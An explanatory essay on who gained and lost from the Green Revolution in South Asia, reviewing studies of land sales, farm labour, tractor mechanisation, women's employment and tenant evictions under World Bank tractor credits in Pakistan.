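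The argument is weakest in assuming that the family needs to raise a fixed sum. If a family sells land to pay for a wedding in a village that is growing richer, the wedding may cost more too. If that cost rises as fast as the price of land, the first part of the argument fails. The second part would still hold if the family had adopted the seeds.

Osmani's main test is a 1986 study by the economist H. S. Shergill, who picked 14 villages at random in a moderately developed district of the Indian Punjab. Official records of land sales are unreliable, so he checked them by interviewing buyers and sellers, and compiled a series of sales from 1952–53 to 1978–79. Until 1966–67, about when the new wheat arrived, the area sold each year grew by 7.9 percent a year. Afterwards it shrank by 1.1 percent a year, even though land prices were rising faster than before.

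The change of direction is striking, and the Green Revolution may have stopped the rise in land sales, but sales stayed far above their earlier level. If they really grew at 7.9 percent a year for 14 years, they had nearly tripled by 1966–67. Twelve years of decline at 1.1 percent a year would have cut them by only about an eighth, so families were still selling around two and a half times as much land each year in the late 1970s as in the early 1950s.

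Shergill also had no comparison villages that went without the new seeds. Osmani points out that population growth in Punjab slowed at about the same time, and this alone could have reduced the number of families in distress. The seeds also spread exceptionally widely in Punjab. Where population was still growing quickly, Osmani expected sales to rise more slowly rather than fall.

A survey in Bangladesh avoids one of these objections because it compared villages with each other, not one period with another. Small farmers sold about 2 percent of their land in villages that had adopted the new technology and 5 percent in backward villages. The two groups of villages had nearly the same amount of land per person and similar patterns of ownership. But they may have differed in other ways, such as soil or roads, that made some villages both quicker to adopt and less prone to distress, so this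 is supporting evidence, not proof.

Both studies concern absolute loss, and both suggest that richer neighbours did not use the Green Revolution to buy out small owners on a large scale. *Green Revolution*, a brief from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), likewise reports that most smallholders kept their land. Peter Hazell wrote the brief and also worked on the North Arcot study, so the brief is not an independent check on that study. Sales figures also leave out evicted tenants.

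### Studies that found wider gaps

By the 1990s, researchers had published so many studies on the subject, with such different conclusions, that the disagreement itself became a research topic. Freebairn (1995), in *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, treated the published studies as data to find out which generalisations 25 years of research could support and why people had interpreted the effects so differently.

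Findings differ partly because of when the fieldwork was done, as in North Arcot, and probably also because of where. Prahladachar points out that most Indian studies covered wheat and rice in districts the government had selected for intensive support, and that most were done within a few years of the seeds' arrival. Studies done that early probably underestimated how well small farmers would eventually do. Their results were probably still too favourable to represent small farmers in other districts, who had poorer supplies of water, fertiliser and credit.

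More recent researchers have tried to avoid both problems by using records from large parts of India over several decades, and some of their findings are less optimistic. Bevis (2024), in *The Green Revolution and Rural Inequality*, reports early evidence that the spread of modern varieties increased inequality in land, in rural incomes and in the schooling of rural women. She presented this at a World Bank conference as unfinished work, with the causes still under study, so it deserves less weight than a completed paper. All three results concern relative loss, so they are compatible with small farmers becoming richer while others gained more.

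*Farming on the Margin* helps explain how land could become more unequally divided without anyone being bought out. It also compares Indian districts, but those that adopted the new seeds quickly may have differed from the others to begin with. To address this, it uses a prediction of how far the seeds would spread in each district rather than relying only on actual adoption. Where the seeds spread more, the number of very small farms rose significantly but the number of large farms did not, and the total area of farmland stayed the same.

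This is close to the opposite of what critics feared, which was that large farms would swallow small ones. A plausible explanation is that higher yields allowed a family to live on less land, so two sons could divide a farm that one would previously have had to leave. In a village with one farm of ten hectares and ten farms of two hectares, if five of the small farms were split between two heirs, the share of land held by the smaller half of the farms would fall from 37 to 27 percent. Measured inequality would rise, even though nobody had sold any land. Whether the heirs were worse off would depend on what each earned from one hectare of modern wheat, compared with what their father earned from two hectares of the old kind, and on what else they could have done.

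Some of the increase in inequality was plainly unwelcome to those at the bottom. *Technological Change, Inequality, and Social Unrest* combines district figures on the new crops with crime records and finds that the crops' spread contributed to a wave of banditry, a crime long associated with class conflict in rural India. The effect was concentrated in districts where the British had collected land revenue through landlords. The paper suggests this was because less of the extra output there reached workers as wages. Other districts had the same seeds, so this is fairly good evidence that older land rules affected who gained from the new crops.

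Land ownership in India is very unequal. Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik (2026) studied about 270,000 villages in ten large states, using a 2011 census. Rediff's *Rural India's Land Inequality* (2026) reports that the richest tenth of rural households own 44 percent of the land, that 46 percent of households own none, and that ownership is more concentrated where farming conditions are better. The Green Revolution did best in such places and may have caused some of this concentration, but good land also attracted landlords long before 1965, and a single census cannot separate the two explanations.

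Large farms may also have kept an advantage that the adoption surveys of the 1970s missed. Batabyal (2026), in *What Did The Green Revolution in India Do To Farm Size-Productivity Relationship?*, describes a U-shaped pattern in which small and very large farms are highly productive and medium-sized farms are the least productive. Small farms do well because families put so much labour into them. He links the pattern to the Green Revolution, which made adoption of new technology rise more steeply with farm size. If that is right, medium-sized farms may have fallen behind because they had more land than a family could work and their owners couldn't afford enough other inputs.

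### The argument over Pakistan

Chaudhry claimed in 1982 that the Green Revolution had narrowed the gap between small and large farms in Pakistan. He defined small farms as under 12.5 acres (about five hectares) and large ones as over 50 acres. By his figures, net income per acre more than doubled on small farms between 1965–66 and 1970–71, from 262 to 581 rupees, and rose 57 percent on large ones, from 132 to 207 rupees.

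Khan (1983), in a comment in the same journal, checked the farm accounts from Pakistani Punjab that Chaudhry had used and found that they covered only 53 households. By Chaudhry's definitions, the 1968–69 accounts included nine small farms and three large ones. The 1970–71 accounts included ten small farms, seven of them in irrigated districts, and two large farms, both in unirrigated districts. Comparing the small and large farms in 1970–71 would therefore largely measure the effect of irrigation. Chaudhry had weighted his averages by irrigated and unirrigated area, but weighting cannot make up for the lack of large irrigated farms in that year's accounts. Khan also wondered whether Chaudhry had kept to his own definitions.

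They also disagreed about how the distribution of land had changed. Chaudhry compared the farm censuses of 1960 and 1972 and found that the largest tenth of farms' share of the land had fallen from 46 to 41 percent. He admitted in a note that the two censuses might not be strictly comparable. Khan replied that the censuses had used very different methods, and cited the economist Akmal Hussain, who had adjusted the 1960 figures to make them comparable. On the adjusted figures, large farms in Punjab had increased their share. The number of very small farms had also risen, but the land they worked had not grown in proportion.

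Khan's argument is stronger in both exchanges, because a dozen farms cannot support a claim about a whole country and an adjusted comparison is more reliable than one its own author doubts. But most of what Khan established concerns relative loss, and some of it is only that Chaudhry had not proved his case. On absolute loss, Khan cites estimates that rural income per person fell between 1963 and 1972 and that more of the rural population dropped below the poverty line. Those years include several before the seeds had spread, and the estimates cover labourers and tenants as well as owners, so they do not show that small owners became poorer or that the seeds were the cause. The evidence from Pakistan suggests that the gap in land widened, at least in Punjab, but what happened to small owners' incomes remains uncertain.

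### Cheaper food and the places left out

Studies of villages that adopted the seeds leave out two large groups, the people who bought the extra grain and the farmers elsewhere who had to compete with it. Both felt the Green Revolution mainly through the price of food. For a farming household, the immediate effect of a lower price is:

gain = (grain bought − grain sold) × fall in price

If the price of grain drops by $20 a tonne, a family that harvests one tonne and eats one and a half saves $10 on the half tonne it has to buy. A family that harvests three tonnes and eats one and a half loses $30 on the grain it sells. If the second family has adopted the new seeds, its bigger harvest may more than make up for this loss. If it farms dry land where the seeds do not grow well, it has no bigger harvest to make up for the lower price.

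Osmani thought poor families of the second kind were rare in South Asia. Evenson and Gollin looked at developing countries more widely and found that such losses did occur. According to the journalist Katie Mantell's summary of their assessment, one of the broadest on the subject, farmers whose yields had not improved lost income as prices fell. This is the clearest case of absolute loss among farmers who owned their land, and the new technology had never reached them.

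Food buyers gained a great deal. Cereal production in Asia more than doubled between 1970 and 1995, according to IFPRI's brief, while population grew by 60 percent. The supply of cereals and calories per person rose by nearly 30 percent, and wheat and rice became cheaper. The number of poor people in Asia fell from 1.15 billion in 1975 to 825 million in 1995, though the seeds were not the only cause. Although his own surveys had found large gains on small farms, Hazell argues in the brief that the poor gained most from cheaper food, chances to migrate and jobs outside farming, and that their gains on their own farms were more mixed.

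Estimates for whole countries are even larger. In 2016 the economists Casper Worm Hansen, Douglas Gollin and Asger Moll Wingender presented a conference paper on 11 crops, including rice, wheat and cassava. They calculated that improved varieties may have led, directly or indirectly, to four-fifths of all economic growth in the developing world between 1960 and 2000, according to tutor2u's *The Green Revolution and Long Term Economic Growth* (2016). Because the share is so high and comes from a conference paper, it should be treated as a preliminary estimate. Even if it is correct, it describes average income. It is good evidence against the idea that the Green Revolution made poor countries poorer, but it cannot show how a smallholder fared compared with the owner of a neighbouring farm.

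The seeds spread where there was enough water, from irrigation or reliable rain. In India, poverty fell little in many of the drier rainfed areas while irrigated areas progressed, and regional gaps widened in China too. People in the dry areas did get cheaper food, and some found work in the districts that were doing well, but according to the IFPRI brief this was rarely enough to stop them falling further behind. Most were worse off only relative to people in the districts that did well, though those who sold grain could also end up worse off than before.

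Sub-Saharan Africa gained much less than Asia or Latin America. Roads were poor and transport was expensive, governments had invested little in irrigation, and their pricing and marketing policies penalised farmers. This made the new seeds and fertiliser too expensive or unsuitable for much of the region. In those places, giving small farmers the same credit and information as large ones would have helped them very little, because the seeds and fertiliser were a poor investment for both.

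## What new seeds and machines did to farm workers

In most of South Asia, the majority of the rural poor work on farms for wages. Those without land had no crops of their own, so the Green Revolution could help them only through cheaper food, more work or higher wages. Critics thought any extra work would soon disappear, because farmers who prospered with the new seeds would buy machines. Osmani reviewed the evidence and concluded that the seeds had created a good deal of work in South Asia and that machines had eliminated part of it.

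### More work from the new seeds

Modern varieties yield more when they are farmed carefully. Farmers who used to scatter seed began to transplant seedlings in lines. They also ploughed and weeded more thoroughly, applied more fertiliser and water, and had a bigger crop to cut and carry. The new varieties ripened sooner, which left time for another crop in the same field. Irrigation let farmers plant in the dry season, when the land would otherwise have lain fallow.

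The economist Mahabub Hossain estimated that switching from traditional to modern seeds in Bangladesh could raise the labour used on an acre by 40 to 50 percent. Field surveys there found that total labour rose by 35 to 40 percent and hired labour by 50 to 80 percent. Suppose an acre had taken 60 days of work, 40 by the family and 20 by hired workers. At the midpoints of the survey ranges, the total would rise to about 83 days, with the family working about 50 and hired workers 33.

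Hired work grew faster even where farms of every size had adopted the seeds. Osmani's main explanation is that most of the extra work comes at the busiest times of the season, when the family is already working as hard as it can and has to hire help. He adds that families with better harvests may choose to work less themselves.

Jute was an exception because it takes more labour than most kinds of modern rice, so a Bangladeshi farmer who switched from jute to modern rice needed fewer workers. But most of the modern rice grown in the jute season replaced traditional rice and other crops that needed less labour, or was planted on idle land.

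### Pumps, tractors and threshers

South Asian farmers mechanised irrigation, ploughing and threshing more than any other operation. Pumps added work because they supplied the reliable water many farmers needed to grow the new varieties or plant in the dry season. Tractors and threshers reduced the need for labour. Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan (2020), in *Gendering Technological Change*, cite a 1988 review of 24 studies that compared farms using tractors with farms using draught animals. The tractor farms used less labour per hectare in 22 of the studies, and at least 50% less in 12.

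Threshers had just as large an effect. Walker and Kshirsagar, in *The village Impact of Machine Threshing and Implications for Technology Development*, timed the work in Kanzara, a village in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Threshing 100 kilograms of hybrid sorghum took about five and a half hours of hired men's labour by hand, four with bullocks and one with a machine.

These figures are for a single crop, but a labourer's income depends on the work available over the whole year. Suppose a crop grown from old seed takes 100 days of work per hectare, and new seed raises that to 140. If machines then remove 30 percent of the work, 98 days remain, slightly fewer than with the old seed. If the farmer also grows a second crop in the same way, the year's total doubles to 196 days.

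Whether labourers gain or lose therefore depends on whether there is a second crop and what made it possible. If only a tractor could clear and plough the field in time, it raised the year's work on a hectare from 140 days to 196. If water and quick-ripening seed would have allowed a second crop without machines, the hectare would have provided 280 days of work, and the machines reduced that by 84 days.

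A survey of canal-watered farms in *Tractor Mechanization in the Punjab* (1975) helps separate the two cases. It measured cropping intensity, which is the area sown over a year as a percentage of the farm's land, so 100 means one crop a year. The last column below uses the invented figures of 140 days per crop with bullocks and 98 with a tractor.

| Farm | Cropping intensity | Days of work per hectare per year |
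|---|---|---|
| Bullocks, no tubewell | 113 | 158 |
| Tractor, no tubewell | 109 | 107 |
| Bullocks and tubewell | 129 | 181 |
| Tractor and tubewell | 162 | 159 |

Among farms without a tubewell, those with tractors grew no more crops than those with bullocks. Among farms with a tubewell, those with tractors grew considerably more, but not enough to offset a 30 percent cut in labour per crop. On these figures, a farmer who acquired both a tubewell and a tractor would have needed about as much labour as before, while one who acquired only a tubewell would have needed 23 more days of labour.

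The survey may overstate the benefits of tractors, because farmers who could afford one probably had better land and more fertiliser too. Economists call this selection bias, an error that arises when the people who chose a technology already differed from those who did not. It affects most early research on tractors, including much of the material in *The economics of tractors in South Asia* (Binswanger 1978). Binswanger collected farm surveys from nearly every farming zone in the Indian subcontinent, many from hard-to-find theses, and made their results comparable.

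According to Osmani, Binswanger's review and several later ones found that tractors had raised yields almost nowhere in Asia. Tractors had sometimes increased the number of crops grown each year in East and South-East Asia, but not appreciably in South Asia. The farms with tractors tended to have better land and use more fertiliser, which should have made them look more productive, so this selection bias makes the finding on yields more convincing. The bias may also have hidden some of the labour that tractors saved, because well-watered and well-fertilised crops need more work.

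### Whether machines had to follow the seeds

Terence Byres argued that the new seeds made machines unavoidable because they created labour shortages at planting and harvest, and rich farmers would buy machines to finish on time. If he was right, labourers could expect to lose the extra work the seeds had created before long. Osmani replied that tractors had brought no clear gain in yields or in the number of crops, so subsidies, low tariffs and cheap loans probably better explained farmers' interest in them.

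His best evidence is from Sri Lanka. Tractors ploughed 36 percent of the rice land there in the main season of 1961–62, about a decade before the new seeds arrived. A Marxist agriculture minister, Philip Gunawardena, had promoted them because he wanted large collective farms. Later governments hoped that tractors would attract educated young people who did not want to plough with buffalo. These machines may have reduced the demand for hired labour outright. Bangladesh adopted the seeds without a comparable push for tractors.

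Binswanger did not expect tractors to contribute much to growth in countries as densely farmed as India. He wrote in 1986 that other industries were unlikely to make farm labour scarce there in the near future. But *The Evolution of Tractorization in India's Low-Wage Economy* (Bhattarai, Joshi and colleagues, 2017) shows that tractors spread even in states with low wages. Annual tractor sales rose from 63,000 in 1982 to 634,000 in 2014. Many owners covered their costs by hiring the machines out, and in 2001 hire to other farms and non-farm jobs took up about 38 percent of tractors' working hours. The spread of tractors is a good reason to distrust forecasts that low wages will keep machines away. It does not overturn the earlier findings on yields, because a tractor can pay for itself by replacing bullocks and workers, even if it does not raise yields.

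The Green Revolution usually created more farm work than it removed. In Punjab, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh, the Indian states with the most machines, labour per hectare fell, but total farm work rose because irrigation let farmers sow a larger area over the year. Local studies in India generally found more demand for hired labour even where total labour fell. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, labourers' real wages rose in several parts of India and did not fall anywhere. But by the late 1980s, further growth in Punjab's and Haryana's harvests was creating very little extra employment.

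### Why poverty barely fell

Most groups of poor people, taken one by one, seemed to have gained. Small farmers harvested more, labourers had more work, and village millers, pump mechanics and traders had more customers. Yet at the start of the 1980s, after more than a decade of the new seeds, there was no sign that mass poverty in South Asia was falling. Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst called this a mystery in their 1989 book, and Osmani calls it the adding-up problem.

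Lipton and Longhurst blamed side effects of growth that worked mainly through wages and food prices. They argued that wages in many places were already higher than the supply of workers would justify, so employers could hire more people without raising pay. Where wages did rise, labourers would spend much of the increase on food and push up its price. And if bigger harvests made food cheaper, more people would be willing to work for the same money, so employers could cut wages. Suppose a labourer earns 10 rupees a day and rice costs 2 rupees a kilogram. If rice falls to 1.60 rupees and the daily wage to 8, a day's work still buys five kilograms.

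Osmani disputes each step. Studies of rural South Asia had shown that wages rise and fall with the demand for labour, even where some people cannot find work. The new seeds increased both the supply of food and labourers' spending on it, so prices need not rise as fast as wages. The argument about cheap food depends on many people being out of work by choice, but most of the rural unemployed were too poor to turn work down.

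Lipton and Longhurst also relied on a study by Gustav Papanek, who found that rural wages in India caught up with changes in food prices within two years. Osmani points out that Papanek had controlled for changes in farm output. Papanek's result therefore shows how wages respond to general inflation, but provides little evidence of how they respond when a bigger harvest makes food cheaper. The objection is strong because the study was Lipton and Longhurst's main evidence for that part of the theory.

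Osmani's own explanation, like Hayami and Ruttan's, is population growth. When sons divide a small farm, some of the plots become too small to support a family, and their owners look for paid work. The number of people seeking wages therefore grows faster than the population. The demand for labour, meanwhile, grows more slowly than the harvest. Labourers gain only if:

growth of output ÷ growth of population > response of labour supply to population ÷ response of labour demand to output

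Suppose the population grows by 2 percent a year, each 1 percent of population growth raises the supply of labour by 1.3 percent, and each 1 percent of output growth raises the demand for labour by 0.6 percent. The supply of labour then grows by 2.6 percent a year, so output has to grow by more than 4.3 percent a year, over twice as fast as the population, for labourers to gain. A country can therefore produce more food per person every year without its labourers gaining.

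In Bangladesh, the number of labouring households seems to have grown much faster than the new seeds increased demand for hired labour. Osmani calculated that between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s the seeds added nearly 15 percent to that demand, while the number of labouring households rose by 60 percent. Food production grew faster than population over the same years. Bangladesh and India were also running out of new land to farm, which had earlier been an important source of work. The Bangladeshi figures are rough, but the gap is wide enough that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

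Punjab is a harder test, because its output grew far faster than its population. Pranab Bardhan, cited by Lipton and Longhurst, found that labourers there had lower wages, less employment and lower wage income in 1974–75 than in 1964–65. But 1974–75 was a year of severe drought and inflation. The real wage, which had averaged 3.39 rupees a day over the previous five years, fell to 2.54. Sudipto Mundle used the same survey data but counted all the labourers' income, and found that income per person had risen by about 50 percent.

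Mundle's figure also depends on its starting year. Labourers' incomes were unusually low in 1964–65, and the rise from 1956–57 was 28 percent. That is still a clear gain in a bad year, so Osmani's argument about Punjab is more convincing. Migrant labourers from Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh held down wages in Punjab, but they also took part of the benefit home to poorer places, which a study of Punjab alone would miss.

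### Why women lost more work

Indian men do more than nine-tenths of the work of preparing land, while women do about a third of the sowing and weeding. Afridi and colleagues found that mechanized ploughing nevertheless reduced women's work far more than men's, because deeper ploughing leaves fewer weeds.

Afridi and colleagues used differences in soil to deal with selection bias. Farmers can plough loamy soil more deeply than clay, and deep ploughing takes more power, so districts with more loam adopted more tractor-drawn equipment. The researchers predicted each district's use of machines from its soil and compared districts within the same state, using 1,083 observations from 1999, 2007 and 2011. Each percentage-point rise in mechanised ploughing reduced women's labour per hectare by 0.7 percent. Their measure of mechanisation rose by 32 points over the period, which implies a fall of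 more than 22 percent in women's farm work. The estimated effect on men was 0.1 percent per point, too small to distinguish from zero.

The method works only if soil affected women's work through machines alone. This may not be true, because ploughing heavy ground by hand or with animals may have favoured male labour long before tractors arrived. Afridi and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for how much farm work women did in each district in 1993–94. The statistical evidence that the effects on women and men differed is also only moderately strong.

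Caunedo and Kala (2022), in *Mechanizing Agriculture*, report a trial in the southern state of Karnataka that does not depend on soil. In 2019, they gave scratch cards to 7,100 farmers in 190 villages. Some cards carried a voucher for machine hire, worth about two hours with a tractor and equipment for smaller farms. Because the vouchers were assigned at random, later differences between the groups are much more likely to come from the vouchers than from existing differences between the farmers.

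Farmers with vouchers were 30 percentage points more likely to hire machines from the rental centres, and used them almost entirely to prepare land. Most of the labour savings came later in the season, in work still done by hand. According to J-PAL's *Vouchers to Help Farmers Access Rental Equipment Markets in India*, men in the farmer's family worked 2.3 fewer days on the farm and women 1.5 fewer. Hired men's work did not change, but hired women lost 4.4 days, more than half of the total reduction.

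Fewer days on the farm could benefit the family. In nearly 90 percent of households, men in the family supervised the hired workers. Machine ploughing left fewer weeds and straighter rows, which made the remaining work easier to watch. This lowered the supervision cost, which is what an employer spends on watching hired workers plus the loss when they work less carefully than a family would. The families then earned more outside farming, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Caunedo and Kala's January 2022 paper reports 3.6 percent, while J-PAL, citing a version from May of that year, reports about 40 percent.

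Caunedo and Kala estimate from a model that the vouchers raised farmers' welfare by 5.5 percent, or 12 percent including the value of changes in how families used their time. Any total for the village would also have to subtract the wages that hired women lost. A lender that counted only the farmers who hired a tractor would miss those losses.

The trial covered one state and little more than one season, while the soil study covered much of India over 12 years but could not assign machines at random. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their shared finding that women lost work after machines had prepared the land is more credible than either result alone. Women who run their own farms may fare differently. CGIAR's *Mechanization supports women farmers' productivity, but impact on empowerment is inclusive*, a brief from an international network of farm research centres, reports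 a small positive effect on their productivity but describes the evidence on wider benefits as inadequate.

### Where displaced workers went

Walker and Kshirsagar's small study in Kanzara is one of the few that followed workers after a machine took over their job. It tracked 30 farming households and 10 landless ones from 1975–76 to 1979–80. A villager bought the first thresher in 1976, and in its first season machines threshed 71 percent of the hybrid sorghum grown by the sampled farmers. The share rose to 82 percent a year later and 99 percent in 1978–79.

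Walker and Kshirsagar could trace 20 people who had earlier threshed sorghum by hand or with bullocks. By the 1978–79 season, six of them had regular farm jobs paid by the month, five did casual farm work by the day, and four had found work off the farm. Three worked only on their own land, and two worked for the government. The casual workers still had trouble finding enough work. Among the few men still threshing in 1977–78, unemployment during the threshing season had risen from 7 percent to about 17 percent.

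Most of these men found other work because Kanzara's main crop was cotton, not sorghum. The threshers reduced the demand for hired men by only about 5 percent in the busiest weeks. Walker and Kshirsagar expected much heavier losses where sorghum was the only crop. They also expected women to do worse if farmers began to thresh pulses by machine. Women did nearly half the work of threshing pigeonpea, which came just before the slackest part of the year. In April, a woman from a landless family had only a one-in-five chance of finding a job.

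Machine threshing cost workers jobs in Kanzara but brought farmers little gain. It saved them one or two rupees per 100 kilograms, and there was no convincing evidence that it helped them grow more second crops. The owner of the first thresher gained the most, keeping 4 percent of the sorghum he threshed as a fee. The fee stayed the same after others bought machines, although each owner then had less grain to thresh.

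Brazil offers a more hopeful example. In a 2016 study, the economists Paula Bustos, Bruno Caprettini and Jacopo Ponticelli used differences in soil and weather to identify where labour-saving, genetically engineered soy would help most, and found that industry grew in those places. In later work, which Caunedo and Kala cite, Bustos and her co-authors stress that this outcome depends on the technology saving labour. In a region that can export its crops, a technology that raises yields and needs more workers may draw people into farming instead. The growth in local industry is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether the people who lost farm work got the new jobs.

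Machines are a much greater threat to labourers' livelihoods when they arrive before jobs outside farming do. Osmani points out that in South Korea and Taiwan, such jobs drew workers away first, and farmers bought machines because labour had become scarce.

While tractors were spreading in India, new work in other industries made up for only part of the fall in rural women's farm employment. Between 1999 and 2011, the share of working-age rural women employed in farming fell from 39 to 27 percent. The share working in construction rose from 1 to 5.4 percent, and the share in manufacturing stayed at about 4 percent. Afridi and colleagues found no sign that mechanisation had increased women's employment in any of the other rural industries they examined.

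## Tenants and World Bank tractor loans in Pakistan

A landlord who buys a tractor may want his tenant's plot back, and the tenant would then lose his whole farm, whereas a labourer who loses work to a machine may find another employer. In 1960 tenants ran 42 percent of the farms in West Pakistan (today's Pakistan) and worked 39 percent of the farmland. Between 1966 and 1970 IDA, the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, provided the country with credits for tractors. *The consequences of farm tractors in Pakistan* (McInerney and Donaldson, 1975) is the bank's evaluation of those credits and of what borrowers did with the tractors.

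### Cheap tractors for large farms

The money went to the Agricultural Development Bank of Pakistan, which lent it to farmers. Ahmad (1972), in *Farm Mechanization and Agricultural Development*, a doctoral thesis on the Pakistani Punjab, describes the terms. Borrowers paid 9 percent interest a year, while another economist put the real cost of lending in Pakistan at 15 percent. IDA barred farmers with less than 75 acres (about 30 hectares) from getting a tractor under its credits. In 1960, fewer than 3 percent of West Pakistan's farms had even 50 acres.

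The exchange rate made tractors even cheaper. For most of the 1960s, importers could buy dollars for tractors at the official rate of about 4.70 rupees, when a dollar cost 8 or 9 rupees on the open market. A tractor priced at $3,000 abroad would have cost 14,100 rupees at the official rate and about 25,500 at the market rate. Taxes offset part of this saving by more than doubling the price of diesel. When the government made importers pay the market rate at the end of the decade, they stopped importing tractors.

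Most of the tractors were also large. In 1966 a World Bank study recommended that farmers in poorer countries skip some of the stages that farmers in richer countries had gone through, including small basic tractors. By 1969 three-quarters of West Pakistan's wheeled tractors had 36 to 55 horsepower. A tractor of about 45 horsepower suited a farm of around 100 acres, so an owner with less land had spare capacity. As Ahmad points out, the owner could plough for his neighbours for a fee or find more land to farm himself, and the two choices would have opposite effects on the people around him.

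### From 45 acres to 109

Many borrowers farmed more land after they got a tractor. In the World Bank's survey, the average borrower's farm grew from 45 acres to 109, according to Kaneda's *Interactions between Agrarian Structure and Agricultural Innovations in Pakistan* (1977). The table converts his percentages into acres for an average farm.

| Source of the added land | Share of the addition | Acres per farm | Who had probably farmed it |
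|---|---|---|---|
| Land the borrower had rented out | More than 40% | About 27 | His own tenants |
| Land newly rented from others | 24% | About 15 | Other owners or their tenants |
| Uncultivated land | 22% | About 14 | Nobody |
| Land newly bought | 12% | About 8 | The sellers or their tenants |

The first row probably explains how someone farming 45 acres could meet a 75-acre minimum. If he owned another 27 acres and let tenants work them, he was close to the minimum before he borrowed. The loan condition would then have favoured landowners who had tenants to evict.

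Kaneda regards only the uncultivated land as a clear gain to society and treats the rest as displacement. That description fits the land borrowers took back from their own tenants, but it is less certain for the land they rented or bought, because some of the owners may have been glad to give up farming.

According to Lockwood (1981), in *Farm mechanization in Pakistan*, the evaluation concluded that tractors earned good returns for the farmers who bought them but did substantial harm to other people, as land passed from tenants to tractor owners and landless families lost jobs and earnings. The private return on a tractor exceeded the return to society because the borrower did not have to compensate anyone he evicted.

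Tractors may not have caused all of the growth of these farms, because the new wheat was spreading in the same years and made land more valuable to everyone. Kaneda also compares the farm censuses of 1960 and 1972, in which the number of farms of up to three hectares fell by 45 percent. This is weak evidence because the two censuses used very different methods, as Khan pointed out in his objection to Chaudhry.

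### Ahmad's nineteen tractor farms

Ahmad's survey is small, but it can separate the effect of tractors from that of tubewells. Between October 1971 and March 1972 he interviewed 50 of the larger farmers in the Punjab, 19 of whom owned tractors. He matched the tractor owners with neighbours who had similar land and farms of roughly 25 to 75 acres but used bullocks or, in some places, hired a tractor. Twelve of the tractor farms were in cotton and rice areas where farmers could pump fresh groundwater. The other seven were in Lyallpur district, where the groundwater was salty and farmers had only canal water.

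He asked the owners how many tenants they had before and after installing a tubewell, and before and after buying a tractor. The tubewell rows below also include farmers who never bought a tractor.

| Machine and area | Tenants before | Tenants after | Owner's own farm before (acres) | Owner's own farm after (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubewell, cotton area | 14 | 8 | 34.5 | 40.3 |
| Tubewell, rice area | 17 | 1 | 26.9 | 43.0 |
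| Tractor, cotton area | 4 | 2 | 41.8 | 54.6 |
| Tractor, rice area | 1 | 0 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
| Tractor, Lyallpur | 12 | 1 | 28.5 | 54.8 |

After the tractors arrived, 14 of 17 tenants lost their land. Ahmad called this large-scale ejection, which is accurate as a proportion, but 17 tenants are too few to give a rate for the whole province. More than half of the land the tractor owners added to their own farms came from these tenants' holdings, and the owners bought or rented the rest.

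Tubewells had already displaced 22 of 31 tenants, or 71 percent. Earlier studies had praised tubewells for raising harvests and employment but ignored the displacement. In the rice area, only one tenant was left on the future tractor farms by the time the tractors came.

Eleven of the 14 evictions that followed the arrival of a tractor were in Lyallpur, where tractors were least useful. Ahmad calculated that a tractor on a 50-acre farm there returned only 3 percent a year, because a water shortage kept the owner from growing more crops. He concluded that landlords took their land back because of the new wheat, and that the tractor enabled them to farm it. One Lyallpur farmer had 45 acres in his own village and another 45 in a village a mile and a half away. He told Ahmad that with the tractor he could handle the second farm himself and would take it over the following year.

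Tractors made no consistent difference to yields. On farms with a tubewell, tractor owners grew more crops a year than farmers who used bullocks, with a cropping intensity of 168 against 144. Farmers who hired a tractor reached 161, so most of this gain did not require owning one.

Tractor owners cut their permanent hired workforce by 19 percent and brought more relatives onto the farm, but they used more casual labour per acre than bullock farms did. The before-and-after count covers only land the owners farmed themselves, so it leaves out the work tenants had done on land they later lost and makes the total effect on employment look better than it was. Ahmad did not trace the evicted families, but he put them first on his list of subjects for further research.

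### The landlord's choice

A tractor subsidy can determine whether a landlord keeps his tenant. Suppose a crop is worth 100 and a tenant gives the landlord half. If the landlord farms the land himself, he pays 35 in wages, and supervising the hired workers costs him another 20. That leaves him 45, so he earns more by keeping the tenant, who gives him 50.

Now suppose a tractor reduces the wages to 30 and the supervision losses to 10. The landlord has 60 left before he pays for the machine. If cheap credit and a favourable exchange rate bring the tractor's cost down to 5, he keeps 55 and evicts the tenant. If he has to pay the full cost of 12, he keeps only 48, and the tenant stays.

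The tenant had also been earning 50. Even if his family gets all the wage work on the land, it now earns 30. The public has spent 7 to make the landlord richer by 5 and the tenant's family poorer by 20, unless the family can earn something elsewhere in the time the machine saves. Evaluators who checked only whether the landlord could repay his loan would count this as a success.

Ending the subsidy would not have saved every tenant from eviction. Ahmad estimated that a tractor on a 50-acre farm with a tubewell in the cotton area returned 46 percent a year at local prices and 32 percent at world prices. Many owners there would still have found a tractor worth buying at full cost. Neither figure includes evicted tenants' losses, so even the lower one overstates the return to society.

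### Seeds, pumps and land laws

By the same reasoning, Osmani expected new seeds on their own to favour tenants, because the crop needs careful work. The main obstacle is that a poor tenant may not be able to afford fertiliser, but the landlord can lend him the money or share the cost. In West Bengal in the late 1970s, landlords often made such loans without interest and shared costs in nearly two-thirds of cases.

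Osmani's best figures come from Bangladesh, where few farmers had tractors. In the main season for modern rice, 35 percent of its growers rented some land, compared with 16 percent of traditional rice growers. This fits his theory, but selection bias may explain part of the difference, since a family with many working members might both rent extra land and choose a crop that needs a lot of labour.

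Ahmad's tubewells are a problem for this argument, because a tubewell raises the need for labour just as seeds do. The two views differ over how fast the costs of farming with hired workers rise as the harvest grows. Suppose water and new seed raise the crop in the earlier example from 100 to 140, leaving aside the cost of the pump, which the landlord pays either way. A tenant on half shares now brings the landlord 70. If wages and supervision losses rise in proportion to the crop, to 49 and 28, the landlord gets only 63 by farming the land himself. If they rise only to 45 and 24, he gets 71 and evicts the tenant.

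The landlord in the second case could instead ask for 52 percent of the crop, which would give him nearly 73 and leave the tenant with a larger income than before. Ahmad thought evictions happened because custom made the shares too rigid for such bargains. He suspected anything that raised the value of land, or made it easier for an owner to handle more of it, could also lead to evictions. He had seen evictions speed up even where a government scheme gathered a farmer's scattered plots into one block.

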